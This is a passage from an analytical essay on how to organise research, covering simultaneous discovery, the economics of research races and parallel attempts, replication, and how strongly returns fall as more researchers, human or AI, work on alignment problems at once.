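Brooks took his remedy from a proposal by Harlan Mills. A "surgical team" has ten members, but one, the surgeon, designs the program and writes the code and its documentation. A copilot knows all the code, challenges the surgeon's ideas and could take over if necessary. The others are an administrator, an editor, two secretaries, a clerk who keeps the records, a toolsmith, a tester and an expert on the programming language. They communicate mostly through the surgeon and have little to negotiate, since nobody else owns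 part of the design. A project of 200 people would then have to coordinate 20 surgeons, which means 190 pairs of people instead of 19,900.

When Brooks wrote, the idea had passed only one small test. Later evidence from open-source projects is consistent with it. Murić and colleagues, as summarized by Gut and Goldman, measured how evenly teams shared work on GitHub projects with fewer than 20 contributors. Four people who do equal amounts of work have an effective team size of four, but if one does 85% and the others 5% each, it is 1.8. Teams with a smaller effective size were more productive, which suggests that it helps to have a few people do most of the work while others contribute occasionally. The result could also arise because a very productive developer makes any team's work look uneven.

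A research group could adopt the same structure, with one or two lead researchers responsible for the argument and others building tools, running experiments and checking results. Some organisations told MATS Research they lacked senior supervisors, and this structure would suit them only if the support staff needed little supervision. The project would also depend heavily on the lead researchers' judgement. Because nobody in the field yet knows which approach is right, a funder might prefer to support several lead researchers who disagree with each other.

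Brooks had the specification for OS/360 written without such a division of labour. The manager of a ten-person design group said his people could write it well in ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. Another manager promised that his 150 programmers, who would otherwise sit idle, would finish on time, and Brooks gave them the job. They finished three months late, the same delay the design group had predicted, and Brooks estimated that the poor quality of the specification added a year to debugging.

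His later advice was to delay hiring the programmers, or to give them work that needs only a rough idea of the design, such as building tools. In the invented agenda, delaying would mean bringing in the labellers only in month four.

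## How often do separate teams make the same discovery?

Small teams that work apart save time on communication, but they may unknowingly do the same work. When two or more teams independently reach the same result at about the same time, they make a simultaneous discovery, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus and Darwin and Wallace did with natural selection.

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently, which they had collected from scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks. AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a summary of their paper, gives the number as 148. Kelly (2010), who quotes some of the cases, says they date from between 1420 and 1901. Five men each had a claim to be the sole inventor of the steamboat, and at least six said they had independently applied electricity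 to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway was not inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further. In 1961 he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), so the discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. As part of his evidence, he cited Henry Cavendish, who left unpublished many discoveries that others later made again. Merton also pointed to how much scientists care about being first, which the historian John Hedley Brooke counts among Merton's more plausible arguments. People who hurry to publish must think a rival could soon make the same discovery, and a discovery credited to one person may be one that others were also working towards until they heard the news and stopped.

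Critics doubted that the cases on such lists were really the same discovery, a dispute Bikard (2013) reviews in *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge*. Jacob Schmookler complained that Ogburn and Thomas had grouped inventions by their general names, although Morse's telegraph and Steinheil's, for instance, were different machines. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, points out that these lists also leave out everything that only one person discovered, so they show that multiples happen but not how often.

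### What chance alone would produce

Suppose N teams each choose one of M equally good problems at random, without knowing what the others have chosen. One team misses a given problem with probability 1 − 1/M, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − 1/M)^N. The expected number of problems that at least one team works on is therefore:

M(1 − (1 − 1/M)^N)

If ten teams each pick one of ten problems independently and at random, they cover about 6.5 of them on average. About 3.5 problems get no team, 3.9 get one and 2.6 get two or more. About six of the ten teams share a problem with at least one other team. Doubling the number of teams raises coverage only to 8.8 problems. If the ten teams told one another their plans, they could cover all ten.

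The historian of science Derek de Solla Price used a version of this model in which 1,000 blindfolded men each reach for one of 1,000 apples. About 368 apples stay untouched, 368 have one hand on them and 264 have two or more. So 63% of the men share an apple, although only 42% of the touched apples are shared. Price thought this pattern was consistent with the cases Merton had collected. The psychologist Dean Simonton drew attention to the untouched apples. In this model, chance produces many multiples but still leaves over a third of the possible discoveries unmade, so a long list of multiples is poor evidence that any particular discovery was bound to happen.

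The amount of real duplication depends on how many problems there are for each team. If ten teams each chose at random from 300 equally good problems, each team would have only a 3% chance of sharing its problem with another. Duplication rises if some problems look better than others. Ten teams choosing at random among ten problems would cover 6.5 of them on average. If each team instead had a 50% chance of picking the same favourite, and otherwise chose at random among the other nine, they would cover 4.9 on average.

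### Surveys, keywords and citations

In 1966 Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists about being "anticipated", which scientists now call being scooped. Clancy reports that 63% said it had happened to them at least once, and 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If people were on average halfway through their projects, about 2.5% of projects would be scooped before completion. That is consistent with the 63% figure, because a scientist who completes 40 projects, each with a 2.5% risk, has a 64% chance of being scooped at least once.

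Painter and colleagues looked for words that were new to evolutionary medicine, a field that applies evolutionary theory to health. Clancy reports that 3,488 new technical words entered the field between 2007 and 2011 and appeared again in a later year. Of these, 197 (5.6%) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks 2% to 3% is closer to the truth, since the same author may have written several of the papers. Even that may overstate how often separate teams make the same discovery, because a shared new word is weak evidence of a shared discovery. For example, "triglyceride" first appeared in the field in 2009 in five unconnected papers, including one on the lungs of newborn rats and another on diet in Samoa.

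Other scientists may be better judges of whether two results are the same. Susan Cozzens observed that teams who make the same discovery have to share the credit, and that this shows in the citations of later papers. *Idea twins* (Bikard, 2020) therefore treats two articles as twins if later papers repeatedly cite them side by side. Bikard's 2013 thesis had found 578 shared discoveries, made by 1,246 teams. *Idea twins* found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers.

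That is fewer than one paper in a thousand, but the method could not have detected most duplicates. Clancy explains that both papers in a pair needed at least five citations, and that Bikard needed the full text of at least three papers citing both. Nobody has worked out how many papers met those conditions. The method also misses cases where the winner took nearly all the credit. It is better for finding examples than for measuring how common they are.

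### Races to describe a protein

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and their records allow a nearly complete count of how often separate teams make the same discovery. Journals require them to upload each finished structure to the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it secret until publication, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used this delay to identify races, in which two or more teams independently uploaded structures of the same protein before any of them made theirs public. They treated proteins as the same if their sequences were at least 50% similar.

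Hill and Stein found 1,611 races among 67,297 projects from 1999 to 2017, involving 3,279 projects, or about 5%. Roughly half of the projects in races won, so the risk of being scooped at this stage was about 3%.

In one case, two teams separately determined the structure of an enzyme bound to its partner protein. A team at Leiden University collected its data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. The Irvine team uploaded its structure first, on 27 March 2013, and the Leiden team followed a week later, probably unaware that it had a rival. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years. Leiden's came out two months later in a less prominent journal and received 39. The Leiden team wrote that the arrangement the Irvine team had found was essentially identical to its own.

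Across all the races, being scooped did less harm than scientists tend to fear. Scooped projects were 2.6% less likely to be published, and their papers received 21% fewer citations. Most of the citation gap arose because scooped papers appeared in less prominent journals, and the gap within the same journal was only 4%. The effects on careers lasted longer. Five years later, scooped scientists were about 6% less likely to be uploading protein structures, and their later work received 20% fewer citations. Teams from leading universities won slightly more often than they lost, which could make these effects look larger than they are, although Hill and Stein adjusted for the differences they could observe.

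Reputation also affected each laboratory's share of the credit. When a well-known laboratory beat an obscure one, it received 65% of the two papers' citations. An obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%.

The 822 structural biologists who answered Hill and Stein's survey put the risk of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%, about nine times the measured rate, and expected a scooped paper to receive 59% fewer citations. Only 9% of the scientists invited took part, and those most worried about being scooped may have been the most likely to answer. Still, a scientist who believes these figures has a strong reason to keep her plans secret, which makes it harder for others to avoid repeating her work.

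### Why the estimates differ so much

The definition of "the same" can change the answer by a factor of several hundred. Until 2013, US patents went to the first person to invent something, and the patent office ruled when two applicants claimed the same invention. Clancy compares the 1,329 rulings from 1998 to 2014 with about 6.3 million successful applications, a rate of 0.02%. In a sample of 1.4 million US patents, examiners later cited about 14% as grounds for rejecting another applicant's claim to a new invention. The higher figure includes applications that overlapped an earlier patent only in part, and some from people who had read the patent and tried to adapt it. It also covers a decade of later applications, while the rulings concern inventions made at nearly the same time. Clancy's upper estimate for real reinvention is 8% over a decade, and he puts little weight on it.

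Protein structures are unusually easy to compare because each has one right answer. Hill and Stein contrast them with economics, where two papers on the minimum wage may use such different data and methods that neither makes the other redundant. Most alignment research is more like economics. Two teams testing deception detectors could study the same question on different models and each learn something the other did not.

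The estimates are too low because a team that gives up when a rival publishes usually leaves no paper to count. The Protein Data Bank partly solves this problem because it eventually releases every structure uploaded to it, published or not. But teams typically upload a structure one to two years after collecting their data, and Hill and Stein's main count excludes anyone scooped during that time. It also excludes races in which the teams finished within two weeks of each other. The share of projects that overlapped with a rival's at some stage must therefore be higher than 5%, though nobody knows by how much.

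Teams also avoid work they know others are doing. Crystallographers, who supply most protein structures, once had an honour system that discouraged people from starting a project already in progress, but it broke down as the field grew. Publishing plans can also discourage duplication. When the US patent office began to publish applications after 18 months, rather than when it granted the patent, the number of later applications that infringed on pending ones fell by 5% to 15%, according to a study Clancy cites. The measured rates therefore include only the duplication that remains after people have tried to avoid it. Teams that chose their problems blindly, as in the chance model, would probably repeat one another more often.

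An average over all projects is a poor guide to the most promising ones. Papers from the protein races received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for other projects. Hill and Stein's model in *Race to the Bottom* predicts that the projects with the highest scientific potential attract the most teams. In their data, the most popular group of proteins had nearly 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

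Clancy calculates that if an idea nobody is currently pursuing has a 2% to 3% chance of being published each year, there is a 54% to 67% chance that it will still be unpublished after 20 years. If the yearly chance of publication is 10%, the chance that it remains unpublished falls to 12%. The calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, which is doubtful for a fast-moving field. The results suggest that Merton was closer to the truth about famous discoveries than about ordinary ones.

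The First World War offers another check on his claim. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations that went to the other side's papers fell by 85%. The titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike with each year of the war, according to research by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger that Clancy describes. If several people would independently make every discovery, the two sides should have kept making the same ones. But the titles may have diverged partly because the war gave each side different problems to solve.

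### Sparse autoencoders in autumn 2023

Alignment research also had a near-simultaneous discovery in 2023. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the model's internal activity hard to read. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites this activity as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hoped each feature would correspond to one recognisable concept.

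On 15 September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, a small group working mostly outside the large AI companies, posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Nineteen days later, on 4 October, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*. Both groups trained sparse autoencoders on the internal activity of language models and reported that the resulting features were easier to interpret than individual neurons. The Anthropic researchers had probably done most of their work before the September paper appeared, since nineteen days is very little time for such a long study.

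The experiments differed. Anthropic trained a very small model with one layer and broke the activity of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. It examined some of these closely, including one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences, and checked whether similar features appeared in a second model trained from a different random start. Cunningham and colleagues used existing public models with up to 410 million parameters. They mostly studied the channel that carries information between layers, and had another language model score how well the features could be explained. They also tested which features mattered when a model had to identify who receives an object in a sentence.

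The two groups had also drawn on the same published ideas. Anthropic researchers had suggested the general approach in *Toy Models of Superposition* in September 2022. That December, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge released an interim report on sparse autoencoders, which they had tested mainly on artificial data. Sharkey later co-wrote the September 2023 paper. Papers since then often cite the two 2023 studies together as the source of the method, so the studies would probably pass Bikard's test for twins. Schmookler might have objected that they shared little more than a general name.

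## Why do research races duplicate work, and when is duplication worth its cost?

Teams also repeat one another's work knowingly, because a team can have good reason to enter a race that already has enough runners.

Suppose a discovery would be worth $10 million to the public, and the first team to make it wins a prize of the same amount. Each attempt costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of success, independently of the others. If several teams succeed, each is equally likely to have been first.

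With four teams, the chance that at least one succeeds is 59%. A fifth team would raise it to 67%, which is worth $0.82 million to the public, less than the $1 million cost of the attempt. But the fifth team would have a 13.4% chance of the prize, worth $1.34 million, so it enters. About $0.5 million of that comes from the other four teams, whose chances fall from 14.8% to 13.4% each. This loss is an externality, a cost that falls on others, so the fifth team has no reason to count it. Teams keep entering until there are eight. They spend $8 million for an expected benefit of $8.3 million, whereas four teams would spend $4 million for $5.9 million.

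Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, analysed a race in which the date of success is uncertain. A firm invests an amount x, which gives it a constant yearly rate of success, h. Working alone, it would take 1/h years on average. If W is the value of the prize when somebody wins it, a the combined rate of the firm's rivals and r the yearly discount rate, the firm's expected profit is:

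W × h/(a + h + r) − x

If each firm succeeds at a rate of 0.1 per year and the discount rate is 5%, one firm alone needs ten years on average, and its expected winnings are worth 67% of the prize today. A second firm halves the average wait to five years and raises the firms' combined expected winnings to 80%. The second firm expects to collect 40% of the prize but adds only 13% to the total, and the other 27% comes out of the first firm's expected winnings.

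Loury showed that research races cause waste in two ways. Each firm spends more than would be best for all the firms together, and new firms keep joining as long as they can expect a profit. More rivals bring the discovery sooner, even though each firm then spends less, but the added speed is worth less to the public than the money spent on it.

### When races attract too few teams

This conclusion holds only if the prize is as large as the benefit to society. If the winner of the race could keep only half of the $10 million, one team would break even and a second would lose money, although the public would still be better off with four. If the winner could keep 70%, four teams would enter, because the two errors would cancel out. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, notes that innovators commonly keep less than the full social benefit, so society often needs more parallel attempts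 than firms find profitable.

A method that makes AI systems safer benefits many people who pay nothing for it. Alignment as a whole could therefore have too few researchers while one fashionable agenda has too many. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) find this kind of imbalance in a model where firms choose among problems. In the model, competition puts too many resources into the problems with the highest returns, and firms tackle those problems too soon.

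### Why rivals choose similar approaches

In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) asked whether competing teams also choose projects that are too similar. In their model, two teams pursue the same goal and society benefits only from the better result. Similar projects tend to succeed or fail together, while unusual ones cost more or are less likely to work.

In a simple example, two teams compete for one prize, and the first has already chosen the standard approach, which has a 40% chance of working for both teams or neither. An unrelated approach has a 20% chance of working. If the second team copies the first, each has a 20% chance of the prize. If it tries the alternative, its chance of the prize falls to 16%, so it copies. The alternative would have raised the chance that somebody succeeds from 40% to 52%. It would also have raised the first team's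 chance of the prize from 20% to 36%, but the second team ignores that benefit. The second team would switch only if the alternative had more than a 25% chance of working, although society would gain from the switch at any chance above zero.

Dasgupta and Maskin tentatively concluded that competing researchers choose projects that are "far too similar". They warned that simultaneous discoveries alone do not prove this, because a sensible planner would also fund parallel attempts and accept some duplicate discoveries. They also left open whether competition leads to too much research overall.

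A team's incentive to copy its rival depends heavily on what it gets if both succeed. In the example, the second team expects half the prize in that case. Suppose instead that two successful firms would sell the same product and cut prices until neither made a profit. Copying would then be worth nothing, and the second team would choose the alternative. Farrell, Gilbert and Katz (2002), in *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity*, point out that fierce price competition gives firms this reason to differ from their rivals. Letina, in *The road not taken*, finds that more intense competition increases the variety of projects and reduces duplication.

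Firms can even diversify their research too much. Farrell and colleagues describe two research paths that each lead to a patent on an equally good way of cutting costs. A firm that expects to succeed on one path still has a reason to pursue the other, to keep its rival from patenting it, even though society gains nothing from the second patent.

Scientists seem closer to the case in which copying is worthwhile. In the protein races, a scooped paper still received about four-fifths as many citations as the winning paper, so a scientist who joined a popular project risked less than she would in a contest with only one prize. The small gap in citations also weakens the incentive to put too much into winning.

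Spreading attempts across more approaches seems to have helped in drug development. *If You Had One Shot* (Arora, Hasan and Miles, 2025) found that when firms ran one more experiment each on average, the diversity of biological targets rose by more than three standard deviations. A one-standard-deviation rise in diversity increased the likelihood that at least one experiment reached human trials by 25.9 percentage points. A firm running a single experiment has reason to pick the favourite target, but if it runs several, it gains little by repeating its own work. However, the firms chose their own targets, so the result may partly reflect fields that had both more plausible targets and better prospects.

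### Credit for the first discoverer

Under the priority rule, the first scientist to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit. Some philosophers defend the rule because it can spread scientists across approaches. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) argues that scientists who want credit may divide their work better than scientists who each follow only the evidence.

Suppose ten scientists are choosing between two theories that cannot both be right. One has a 60% chance of being right and the other 30%, and whoever works on the right theory will eventually prove it. If everyone works on the likelier theory, each scientist has a 6% chance of being the first to prove it. Anyone who switched to the other theory would be working on it alone and would have a 30% chance. Scientists keep switching until seven work on the first theory and three on the second, at which point nobody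 can gain by moving. The chance that somebody is working on the right theory has then risen from 60% to 90%.

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that the priority rule allocates effort especially well when a second success adds little to the first. In the example, if everyone who proved the right theory received full credit, all ten would go back to the favourite, because working on the same theory as others would no longer reduce anyone's reward.

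Kitcher's result and Dasgupta and Maskin's can both be right, because Dasgupta and Maskin compare competitors with an ideal planner, while Kitcher compares credit-seekers with scientists who all choose the favourite. The priority rule can therefore produce more variety than a shared love of truth and still neglect unlikely theories. If a third theory had a 5% chance of being right, nobody would work on it, because everyone already has at least an 8.6% chance of credit, but a planner would move one of the seven to it.

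The priority rule also works less well when scientists don't know what others are doing. The seven-to-three split requires everyone to know how many people work on each theory and to agree on each theory's chances of success. But the rule makes scientists fear being scooped, so they keep their plans secret, and others lack some of the information the split requires. Michael Weisberg reports on his research page *Division of Cognitive Labor* that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models and got qualitatively different behaviour. They concluded that the models are not robust enough to show that the priority rule ensures the best division of work.

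### Several attempts at once

A planner who controlled every team would still pay for parallel attempts when nobody could tell in advance which would work. If each of N independent attempts fails with probability q, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − q^N. Five attempts with a 20% chance each therefore have a 67% chance of producing at least one success. The planner can run them all together or stop as soon as one works:

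| Plan | Attempts used, on average | Periods taken, on average | Longest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five at once | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Two, then three more if both fail | 3.9 | 1.6 | 2 |
| One at a time | 3.4 | 3.4 | 5 |

All three plans have the same overall chance of success. Moving from one attempt at a time to two rounds saves 1.7 periods and adds about half an attempt. Running everything at once saves another 0.6 periods but adds more than one further attempt. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, showed that under a wide range of assumptions, each further saving of time costs more than the last. Paying more for speed makes sense when each year with the answer is worth more. Under a deadline of one period, trying one approach at a time gives a 20% chance of success, compared with 67% for trying all five at once.

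Scherer also found that the cheapest way to spread attempts over several rounds is to start with a few and run more in each later round, since an early success would make the rest unnecessary. For 60 attempts with a 5% chance each, the cheapest six-round schedule is 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17 attempts. Running ten in each round costs only about 3% more, so a manager doesn't need to get the pattern exactly right.

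Splitting attempts into two rounds can be substantially more profitable than running them all at once. In a paper that first appeared in 2007, Scherer considered attempts that each cost $1,000 and have a 1% chance of success, where success brings in $25,000 a year. If all the attempts must run in the first year, the most profitable plan has 108 of them and a 66% chance of success. With two yearly rounds, the most profitable plan has up to 174 attempts, an 83% chance of success and an average duration of 1.4 years. A third and fourth round add little profit. These figures exclude anything researchers learn from the first round's failures, which would make a second round even more useful.

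Some parallel attempts pay for themselves by preventing an expensive mistake. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), written at the RAND Corporation, recommended parallel projects when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. In an example Nelson published in 1961, a prototype aircraft costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The design has a 40% chance of proving good, in which case completing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, completing it takes $100 million and 50 months.

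With one prototype, the project costs $90 million and takes 58 months on average. Building two at once reduces the averages to $88 million and 51 months. A third cuts the average time to 46 months but raises the cost to $91 million. Scherer pointed out that Nelson had not considered building prototypes one after another. A manager who abandons a poor design and tries again, up to three times, spends only $80 million on average but waits 66 months. Parallel work is therefore the right choice only if the 15 to 20 months it saves are worth the extra money.

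Parallel approaches were worth their cost during the Manhattan Project. Scherer recounts that the US authorities initially supported five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb, each expected in May 1942 to cost about $100 million. The apparent ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the centrifuge was one of the two favourites, but engineers could not get it to work well enough, and the government cancelled its production plant in November 1942. The other favourite, gaseous diffusion, and electromagnetic separation together supplied the material for the Hiroshima bomb. If the authorities had backed only the centrifuge, they would have had to start again almost a year later.

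### Attempts that share an assumption

The formula 1 − q^N holds only if the attempts succeed or fail independently. Suppose they all depend on one assumption, which has a 50% chance of being false. Each attempt still has a 20% chance of success, because it has a 40% chance if the assumption is true and none if it is false.

| Attempts | Chance of success if independent | Chance if all share the assumption |
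|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 32% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% |
| 10 | 89% | 49.7% |

Adding more attempts that rely on the same assumption cannot raise the chance of success above 50%, because the assumption has only a 50% chance of being true. An eleventh such attempt would add about a tenth of a percentage point. An attempt that didn't rely on the assumption would add ten points, even if its own chance of success were only 20%. If a test that takes little work could show whether the assumption is true, running it first would avoid wasting all ten attempts half of the time.

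Five teams building deception detectors could easily all train on the same labelled examples. If the labels are wrong, all five detectors may fail for the same reason. A funder who counted teams or methods would not notice this risk, because the detectors might otherwise differ in every technical detail and the teams might be in different countries. She would have to ask each team what must be true for its approach to work, and look for answers they all share.

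Having one organisation run all the attempts may not reduce duplication. Scherer observed in 1966 that parallel projects within an organisation tend to follow a fairly narrow line favoured by its professional leaders. His example was the Air Force's early emphasis on heat sinks, which protect a warhead by absorbing the heat of re-entry. In the drug data, however, firms with more experiments covered a wider range of targets. An organisation with several projects can avoid repeating itself more easily than separate rivals can, but its leaders may not notice an assumption they all share.

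Gans and Gius, in *More Paths or More Contrast?*, distinguish the number of paths an organisation keeps open from how much those paths differ. When the budget is fixed, adding paths gives more chances of finding a good one, but it spreads learning more thinly and leaves less money for the paths that differ most. In the table above, two attempts that rest on different assumptions have a 36% chance of success, which is higher than the chance for two attempts that share an assumption. Five attempts that share an assumption reach only 46% and cost two and a half times as much as two attempts.

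### Checking a result

Repeating an experiment can be useful even after somebody has succeeded. Dasgupta and Maskin count a second discovery as worthless but exclude independent confirmation, which they call "a different matter altogether". Replication means repeating a study to find out whether its result holds. It differs from accidental repetition, where a team thinks it is doing something new, and from trying another approach to the same goal. A second detector that works by a different method does not show whether the first one's results were sound.

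Suppose a team reports that its detector works, and outsiders think there is a 70% chance that it does. A replication would confirm a true result 80% of the time and a false one 10% of the time. A successful replication would raise the chance that the detector works to 95%, while a failed one would lower it to 34%. A second success would raise the chance only from 95% to 99%. The first replication is therefore worth much more than the second, especially if other groups are about to spend years building on the result.

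The replication must be able to catch the original mistake. If the second team reused the first team's mislabelled examples, it might confirm a false result 70% of the time instead of 10%. A successful replication would then raise the chance that the detector works from 70% to only 73%.

Accidental duplication can also serve as a check. When the Leiden team found essentially the same enzyme structure as the Irvine team, its paper gave other biologists more reason to trust both results. But these checks happen only where teams race, usually on the most popular problems. A planned replication can focus on the results that most other work depends on. It may also take less effort, because the second team can follow a published method instead of developing one.

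Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, argues that the priority rule systematically discourages replication, and that Kitcher's and Strevens's favourable view of the rule relies on strong unstated assumptions about how well findings replicate. If many first discoveries are wrong, a rule that rewards only the first will sometimes give credit for an error and nothing to the person who exposes it. A funder who wants an important result checked may have to pay someone specifically to do so.

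## How strongly do returns fall as more researchers work at the same time?

A funder deciding how many people to support needs to know how strong crowding is. The crowding exponent, which measures this, comes from an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^φ

A is the level of technology already reached, such as the efficiency of a training method, and the rate of progress is how much A rises in a year. L is the number of researchers working at the same time, δ is a constant for how productive each one is, and λ is the crowding exponent. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises the rate by only 41%, so each researcher gets 29% less done. One more researcher adds about λ times the average researcher's output, which is half the average when λ is 0.5.

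The last exponent, φ, describes how past discoveries affect present work. It is positive if they help more than they hinder, and negative if depletion outweighs the help. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes φ as 1 − β, where β measures how much harder each further percentage improvement becomes. If β is 0.5, φ is also 0.5. Once A has quadrupled, the same researchers then add twice as much to it each year as they did at the start, but the percentage growth rate has halved because A is four times as large.

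### Why growth data give only a ratio

Suppose that for decades the number of researchers in a field grows by 6% a year and its technology improves by 3% a year. For growth to stay steady, the extra researchers must offset the rising difficulty, so λ × 6% has to equal β × 3%. We can therefore infer that λ is half of β, but not the value of either. A field with no crowding and severe depletion (λ = 1, β = 2) would have the same history as one with more crowding and less depletion (λ = 0.5, β = 1). *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, explains that the ratio λ/β governs long-run growth in any model that uses Jones's equation.

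If the number of researchers suddenly doubled, progress would immediately become twice as fast in the first field but only 41% faster in the second. In the long run, both fields would end up 41% ahead of where they would otherwise have been, because the first would run into harder problems sooner. The ratio alone could therefore be enough for planning over the next century, but planning for a five-year deadline requires λ.

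A sudden change in the number of researchers could separate the two, but other things usually change at the same time. A war that doubles a field's staff, for example, usually changes its goals as well. Comparing large fields with small ones is also difficult, because promising problems attract more people. And if the most able people join a field first, output per person falls as the field grows, even if researchers don't hinder each other. Copies of an AI system would all be equally able, so an exponent estimated from human researchers may overstate crowding among AI researchers.

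λ is easier to measure because doing so doesn't require knowing φ. If two teams of constant size work towards the same milestone, they face the same difficulties, so depletion affects both equally. If one team is N times as large as the other, it reaches the milestone N^λ times as fast. Alignment researchers have no agreed scale of progress, but they could still ask how much sooner a larger team would finish a particular piece of work.

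### Measurements, assumptions and judgements

The software studies come close to measuring this. The results of Gote and colleagues imply an exponent of 0.49 to 0.64 among open-source teams that collaborated to a similar degree, and 0.66 to 0.80 without adjusting for collaboration. Sornette and colleagues found an exponent of the same kind, 4/3. All these figures are for code, and a research agenda could have a quite different exponent.

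Models of automated AI research often assume a value for λ. The writer Ramez Naam collects some of these assumptions in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* In an illustrative model by Eth and Davidson, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, so λ is 1. Chan and colleagues (2026) assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.4. Naam thinks both are far too optimistic, given how little AI agents have so far gained from working in large groups.

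In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) model research as needing both labour and computing power for experiments, so doubling the labour alone doesn't double the research effort. When only labour grows, the exponent is therefore λ multiplied by α, where α is labour's share of the research effort and is less than 1. If λ were 0.8 and α were 0.5, doubling the researchers alone would raise the rate of progress by 32%, compared with 74% if computing power doubled too.

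They estimate the ratio of this combined exponent to β at between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They base this on how fast research inputs and software have grown, adjusted for limited computing power and for AI systems becoming more capable. Growth data of this kind give more information about the ratio than about λ.

Another of their estimates gives a rough idea of the combined exponent. They consider AI systems that could replace each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, while computing power for experiments stays the same. Labour would grow 900-fold, but they expect software progress to become only 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. The median corresponds to an exponent of 0.31, and the ends of the range to 0.10 and 0.51. They based the speed-up on surveys of AI researchers, a list of what such systems could do and a simple model,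 and say they have little confidence in the specific numbers.

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, has suggested a median of about 0.55 for changes of a likely size, with 0.4 also plausible. These figures are his judgement, not measurements. He gave them in an online discussion, replying to someone who had proposed a median of 0.4 but admitted that there was hardly any evidence to determine the number and that it might be as low as 0.2.

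Greenblatt checked the numbers by working out how much faster a smaller group would have to think to match a larger one. At 0.4, 100 researchers running at 2.5 times normal speed would match 1,000 at normal speed, which seemed reasonable to him. But one average researcher at 16 times normal speed would match 1,000 too, which he found hard to believe. He therefore doubted that 0.4 could hold all the way from 1,000 researchers down to one, even if it held for smaller changes. He also suspected that the lower figures included the effects of computing shortages, while he was only comparing more researchers with faster ones.

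### The cost of haste

Suppose a programme has E researcher-years of effort and spreads them evenly over T years. E/T people then work at any one time. If the problems stay equally hard, each year yields (E/T)^λ units of progress, and the whole programme yields:

progress = T × (E/T)^λ = E^λ × T^(1−λ)

If λ is 1, time cancels out and only total effort matters. If λ is 0.5, time matters as much as effort. Quadrupling the researcher-years over the same period would double progress, and so would spreading the original researcher-years over four times as long.

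A hundred researchers working for ten years use 1,000 researcher-years. A funder who wants the same result in two years must make the work go five times as fast, which takes 5^(1/λ) times as many people.

| Crowding exponent | Researchers needed to finish in two years | Researcher-years used | Share of the work that 500 people would do in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 855 | 1,710 | 67% |
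| 0.55 | 1,870 | 3,730 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 45% |
| 0.4 | 5,590 | 11,180 | 38% |

The last column shows the effect of spending the same 1,000 researcher-years five times as fast. At an exponent of 0.5, more than half of the progress is lost. Depletion would change this column, because a team that falls short never reaches the hardest part of the work. Depletion would not change the number of researchers needed, because that figure assumes the fast and slow programmes reach the same point and so meet the same problems.

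A moderate speed-up takes much less extra effort. Finishing in five years instead of ten takes 2.5 times as many people at an exponent of 0.75, four times as many at 0.5 and 5.7 times as many at 0.4. Total effort rises by 26%, 100% and 183% respectively.

The number of researchers needed depends heavily on an exponent that nobody knows well. Greenblatt's two figures, 0.55 and 0.4, differ by less than the estimates from a single study of software teams, yet 0.4 requires three times as many researchers as 0.55 for the two-year programme. An exponent of 0.2 would require 312,500. The formula is therefore of little use for setting a hiring target, although it does show that finishing sooner takes more total effort whenever the exponent is below 1. It also leaves out the time needed to train newcomers, which would take up a larger share of a two-year programme than of a ten-year one.

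### Why a power law cannot hold for any number of researchers

Taken literally, the formula sets no limit on how much extra researchers can speed up the work. At an exponent of 0.5, about 1.3 billion researchers could do the ten years' work in a day. In July 2026 Trammell objected to the standard growth models on these grounds. He argues that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, make the changes and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line might let them run many of the tests at once, but without one, adding engineers could not eliminate the waiting.

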